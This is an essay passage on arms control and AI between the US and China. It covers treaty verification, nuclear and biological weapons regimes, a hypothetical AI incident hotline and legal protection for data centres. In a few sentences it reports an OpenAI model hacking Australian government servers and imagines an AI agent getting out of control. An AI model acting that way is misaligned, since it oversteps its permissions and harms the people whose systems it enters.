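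The United Nations Charter already forbids most wars, and the Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war as an instrument of national policy in 1928. Germany, Italy and Japan all joined the pact and later went to war anyway. Some scholars think it still did lasting good by making conquest less legitimate, and a peace treaty might strengthen that norm. But it would not solve the commitment problem, because inspectors can't verify that a government has given up war. The hope that a superintelligence would respect the treaty is even more speculative, since it assumes the system would care about human agreements. The convention on AI and cyberweapons might do more to avert a preventive attack if it included specific, verifiable limits.

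### The case against agreements

Suppose a government that secretly cheats on an agreement gains *g* if it goes undiscovered and loses *c* if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of discovery, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pc*. With *g* at 100 and *c* at 50, inspectors could deter cheating by catching two cheats in three. If the prize were a decisive strategic advantage, raising *g* to 1,000, they would have to catch more than 95 percent. An agreement on superintelligence would therefore need its best inspections where a small hidden improvement could matter most.

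Delay could also help the country that is behind. Situational Awareness argues that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race to AGI, and a reader who accepts this will see every month of American restraint as helping China. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar objection to the 2025 statement on superintelligence, pointing out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An eight-month pause now by American companies alone would use up roughly their whole lead.

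Even a pause by both countries could favour China, because Huawei could use the time to build better chip factories. If both countries kept making chips without using them for frontier training, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended. That would be the kind of rapid shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model.

A mutual agreement would address the objection to stopping alone, since each country would stop only if the other did. Cheating is a harder problem, but inspectors might not need to catch every violation if they could discover the important ones early. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from enough material for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. An AI agreement could aim for similar warning by limiting idle chips and requiring notice of large training runs. But nobody knows how to measure how many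 months a country is from superintelligence, and a better algorithm could shorten the warning without any change in hardware.

People who oppose delay because it would help China also assume that winning would be safe. If the winner is likely to lose control of its AI, or if rivals would attack the leader before it finished, it may be reasonable to accept a smaller lead in exchange for a lower risk. People who expect neither danger will understandably reject that trade.

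A comprehensive ban therefore looks out of reach for now, but smaller agreements could still be worth making. The two governments could exchange estimates of their chip stocks, let inspectors visit a few data centres, and give notice of their largest training runs. If one government cheated, the other would lose some information and trust, but it probably wouldn't lose the race as a result.

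## Arms control and crisis channels for nuclear, biological and nanotechnology weapons

If somebody wrecked an AI laboratory's main training site, the governments involved would need a quick way to reach each other and rules that kept nuclear and biological weapons out of the dispute. Exchanging estimates of chip stocks would be little help in such a crisis. The table lists the main rules and channels as of December 2026.

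| Measure | Legally binding? | Who has accepted it | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | No | United States, Britain, France, China | No |
| New START limits on nuclear forces | Expired in February 2026 | United States, Russia | Not any more |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | About 190 states | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | No | United States, China | Each side can see whether the other answers |
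| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | 190 states | It has no inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | 193 states | Yes, by international inspection |
| Laws of war on attacking civilian sites | Yes | All states, though not every treaty | Usually only after an attack |
| Pledge not to attack nuclear sites | Yes | India, Pakistan | A physical attack would be obvious |

The binding measures all predate modern AI. The two that governments wrote with AI in mind are promises that either side could drop tomorrow.

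### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which also covers the warnings and advice a leader receives. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not seem to have made an equivalent pledge, and North Korea's threat of automatic retaliation seems at odds with one.

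Perry World House, a policy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments can disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself relatively easily, though they have not yet formally committed to renouncing one. Disavowal is easy because hardly any leader wants to hand over that power. The harder cases are those where a person makes the decision but contributes very little to it. Suppose one program reports incoming missiles, another recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to approve it. The president has made the decision, so the country has kept the Lima pledge. Russia's Perimeter system might also comply, because it reportedly leaves the last step to officers in a bunker.

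Nobody can verify the pledge, either. Even if China let American inspectors read its launch-control software, it could install a different version the next day.

The pledge still has some value because an officer who opposes automation can cite it. A more useful pledge might require confirmation of an attack from at least one sensor whose data reaches people without passing through any AI. A government could adopt that rule without waiting for others, and would have good reason to, because it would protect the government from its own false alarms.

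### The nuclear treaties

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about whether the US arsenal is big enough now that China is building up its own. The inspections had ended long before, because both countries stopped them during the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. (SIPRI's estimate that each country has almost 1,800 deployed warheads doesn't mean that either broke the limit. The treaty counted a bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.)

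The expiry matters to a dispute over AI because both countries have thousands of warheads in storage. If Russia believed that American AI could find its mobile launchers, it could load more warheads onto its other missiles without breaking any agreement, and the United States would have no right to send inspectors to count them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, is still in force. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. According to Perry World House, they could not agree even after the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The failure doesn't change any country's legal duties, but it may make the treaty easier to abandon for a government that decides AI has made its ordinary armed forces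 obsolete. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it considers its supreme interests at risk.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and made no commitment to cut their arsenals. It quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

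The history of that sentence supports him. Reagan and Gorbachev first issued it jointly in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Russia endorsed it again in January 2022, then invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats to deter other countries from intervening.

### Could AI get nuclear talks moving?

Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Cold War arms control suited two superpowers, and it may not work for three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes in several regions. Worry about military AI has given governments a new reason to talk, and has already produced modest progress outside the usual arms control formats.

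Shifting talks from nuclear weapons to AI could matter most to China. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But China is one of the two leading countries in AI, so it can join negotiations on AI without accepting junior status or revealing how few warheads it has.

Perry World House considers two common objections to AI arms control overstated: that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up, and that private companies control it. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so negotiators have years rather than months to influence how they use it. Because AI comes from commercial firms, some of the standards for testing it are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

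The point about slow absorption seems too optimistic to me. A defence ministry may need years to approve an AI system for early warning, but an analyst can open a chatbot in seconds. The false report about a Chinese ship reached American commanders that way, and an agreement covering only officially approved systems would probably have missed that use.

Rivals also tend to agree most easily on measures that change the least. An American promise not to use AI to hunt for Chinese submarines would reassure China much more than a promise about who gives the launch order, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to give up that use of AI.

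### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Arms control specialists usually take "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, but the two leaders seem to have meant something closer to good relations. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by DigiChina at Stanford University, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

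Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the most specific result. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. The written record consists of two separate lists of outcomes, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

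ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions, which nearly match. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither defines an incident. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to systems far better than people. The dialogue was due to meet "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. China's list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

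US and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They agreed that practical communication measures are important and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither side announced that it had signed the memorandum.

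Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. That account does not mention military decisions or the incident channel promised in September. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

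Neither side has explained how human involvement would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but at another he spoke only of "major" actions. Under the narrower rule, a general could let an AI system choose and launch a cyberattack on a data centre if nobody considered the attack major. The broader rule would not have stopped the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, because people were involved at every stage of that mistake.

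### How an incident channel might handle a wrecked training site

Neither government has published a procedure for the AI incident channel, so the one described below is only one plausible version. The example is the crisis imagined earlier, in which engineers find malicious code at an American laboratory's wrecked training site.

1. The laboratory tells the US government. A private company might want several days to make sure of its facts and talk to its lawyers, so the channel would work much better if the law required a report within hours.
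2. An American duty officer contacts a Chinese counterpart, who needs permission to answer. This has gone badly before. In 2001 American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone useful in Beijing after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.
3. The first message gives facts and asks a question. It might name the site and the time of the failure, ask whether China knows of anything similar, and ask it to halt any operation it is running. If the United States has not changed the readiness of its nuclear forces, the message should include that too.
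4. China replies. It might deny everything, report the same code in its own data centres, or admit that a Chinese company's AI agent had got out of control.
5. Each side warns the other about any military movements that satellites will pick up anyway, such as a planned exercise with mobile missile launchers.

A call could help most if the attack was an accident. During Xi's September visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert's opinion article *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that this raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions without a political decision. Australia, an American ally, was never likely to retaliate. If an American company's agent had instead got into a Chinese military network, an early call from Washington offering to help shut it down might have prevented escalation.

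A bare denial is worth almost nothing, because China would deny the attack whether or not it was guilty. Evidence is different. Suppose the FBI is 80 percent sure that China did it. Suppose also that an innocent China would hand over useful technical records 60 percent of the time, but a guilty one only 10 percent of the time. If the records arrive, the chance that China is guilty falls to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40 percent.

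If China refuses, the chance rises to 90 percent. I made up these inputs, but they suggest officials should agree in peacetime on which records they would exchange. Otherwise an innocent government might look guilty for refusing when it is only protecting its secrets.

Governments can also lie through a crisis channel. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister assured Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, when Kennedy already knew about the missiles. A guilty government could use the AI channel to buy time, or report invented incidents to learn how much its rival could detect. The United States and Russia set up a line for cyber incidents in 2013, and Washington used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. Moscow received the warning, but historians will probably never know whether it had any effect.

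Regular use of crisis channels would help officials learn whom to call and how far to trust them. A good model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters over the past year, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Similar meetings about AI could review the year's suspicious failures when tensions are low.

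### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins for anything but peaceful purposes. It also forbids equipment designed to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose and not on a list of diseases, it covers agents that were unknown when the treaty was signed in 1972, including any designed by AI. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war.

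The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections on its territory, and Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union then secretly ran a biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. Inspection is also harder than for nuclear weapons, because vaccine and weapons laboratories use much the same equipment, and a state that cheats can destroy its stocks and grow more later.

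Diplomats spent more than six years trying to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Many governments file voluntary annual reports, which nobody verifies. A working group has discussed compliance and verification since 2023, but it missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The next full review of the convention is due by 2027.

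Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the convention. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out three ways in which AI could help:

- It could pick out organisms whose genes look engineered, in samples from patients or from sources such as waste water.
- It could search scientific papers, research partnerships and equipment orders for suspicious patterns.
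- It could combine medical and environmental data to spot outbreaks early and judge whether they look natural.

They also warn that AI could help a state evade the convention. A government could hide a real programme by filling journals and purchasing records with innocent-looking activity, or by spreading the work over so many small sites that none looked suspicious. Publishing how the monitoring system caught one violator would show others what to avoid.

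A more basic weakness is that an alert from such a system would not prove that a laboratory was doing forbidden work. Suppose the system watches 20,000 laboratories, ten of which are doing such work. If it flags 90 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will produce nine true alerts and about 200 false ones. Inspectors could visit all the flagged laboratories in a year or two, which would be much better than having to choose among 20,000. If inspectors had no right to visit, governments would have only a list of accusations, most of them wrong, and a government might act on one of these when tensions were high.

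Who runs the system also matters, because neither China nor the United States would readily trust the other's software to judge its own laboratories. An international body could run the system on data from all its members, though a state with something to hide would presumably supply bad data.

### Nanotechnology and the law

No treaty deals specifically with nanotechnology weapons, but existing law covers some of them. *Nanoweapons* (2017), a discussion paper from the British non-profit Article 36, explains that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban nanoscale versions of known poisons and germs, as well as tiny devices built to deliver them. There is also a strong argument that the bans cover new materials that disrupt the body in similar ways.

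Other rules might apply to particular devices. A 1980 protocol forbids weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect, which could rule out some very small particles. The law also bans booby traps that go off when someone does something apparently safe, and Article 36 suggests that this might cover a nanodevice triggered by breathing. Armies also may not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects they cannot confine to military targets. A self-replicating weapon that spread out of control would surely break that last rule.

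Existing arms control rules have some serious gaps. The most worrying scenario in Gubrud's work, a molecular factory that copies itself and then makes ordinary missiles and drones by the million, would probably be legal, since the factory is not a weapon and the missiles are not banned. A machine that consumed equipment without harming people would also fall outside the chemical and biological treaties. Some rules apply only above a certain weight or calibre, so they might not cover very small weapons. A gun made without metal could also get past existing detectors.

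Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether each new weapon is lawful before they use it. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and many don't review theirs at all. A government that has secretly developed a decisive weapon is unlikely to give it up because its own lawyers object.

The non-profit wants governments to monitor the technology and name nanomaterials in their weapons reviews. This seems about right for now. Others have proposed a new treaty, but negotiators would struggle to define a self-replicating weapon that nobody has built, let alone agree on how to detect one.

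### Protecting AI sites

In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids a state to use force unless it is defending itself against an armed attack or has the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack, so on most lawyers' reading, self-defence does not justify bombing a data centre to stop it. Some governments claim a right to act first against an imminent threat, and Israel defended its 2025 attack on Iran partly in those terms. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would probably interpret "imminent" even more broadly.

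During a war, armies may attack only military objectives. The 1977 protocol defines these as things that contribute effectively to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, as China has, but it accepts a broadly similar definition. A data centre that serves only shops and hospitals is therefore not a lawful target, but one that also runs military intelligence software may be.

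An unfinished AI model is harder to classify. "Purpose" includes intended future use, so an attacker could argue that the model would direct the enemy's weapons. But an attack must offer a definite advantage, and the advantage of destroying a model that might turn out to be powerful is close to a guess. The United States takes an unusually broad view of what it may attack, including some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort. China could use the same argument to justify attacking American AI companies.

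The law protects data less clearly than buildings. The 2017 *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports a majority view among its experts that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. If that view is right, deleting a model worth billions of dollars from a civilian data centre might be lawful, even though burning down the building would not be. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for protecting civilian data. In 2015, China and the United States endorsed a UN norm against using cyberattacks to damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but the norm is voluntary and each country decides what counts as critical.

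India and Pakistan have a simpler agreement, made in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites it covers, including in 2026, less than eight months after their armed forces bombed each other. The agreement has no inspections, and each side has suspected the other of leaving sites off its list. It covers only reactors, fuel plants and similar facilities, so it did not protect the Pakistani military bases that India hit in 2025.

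China and the United States could copy this for AI. Each would list its largest civilian data centres once a year and promise not to attack any on the other's list. The lists would reveal little, since satellites can already see buildings that size. They might also encourage openness, because a government that kept a data centre secret would get no protection for it.

Data centres differ from nuclear sites in ways that matter for such a pledge. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation over the attacker's own territory, so India and Pakistan both have a selfish reason to keep their word. Destroying a data centre would mostly harm its owner and customers. A listed data centre, unlike a reactor, might also run military software, and the other government would want a way to check that it didn't. The pledge would also be hard to reconcile with MAIM's threats of sabotage. If one country seemed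 weeks away from superintelligence, its rival might decide that the promise no longer mattered.

The two governments could partly answer that last objection by protecting only sites where inspectors could look for large training runs. A government that wanted to build superintelligence in secret would then have to use an unprotected site. If the two governments couldn't agree on inspectors, they could still promise not to physically attack listed sites, since any violation would be obvious at once. They would leave hacking, the more likely form of sabotage, to the incident channel.
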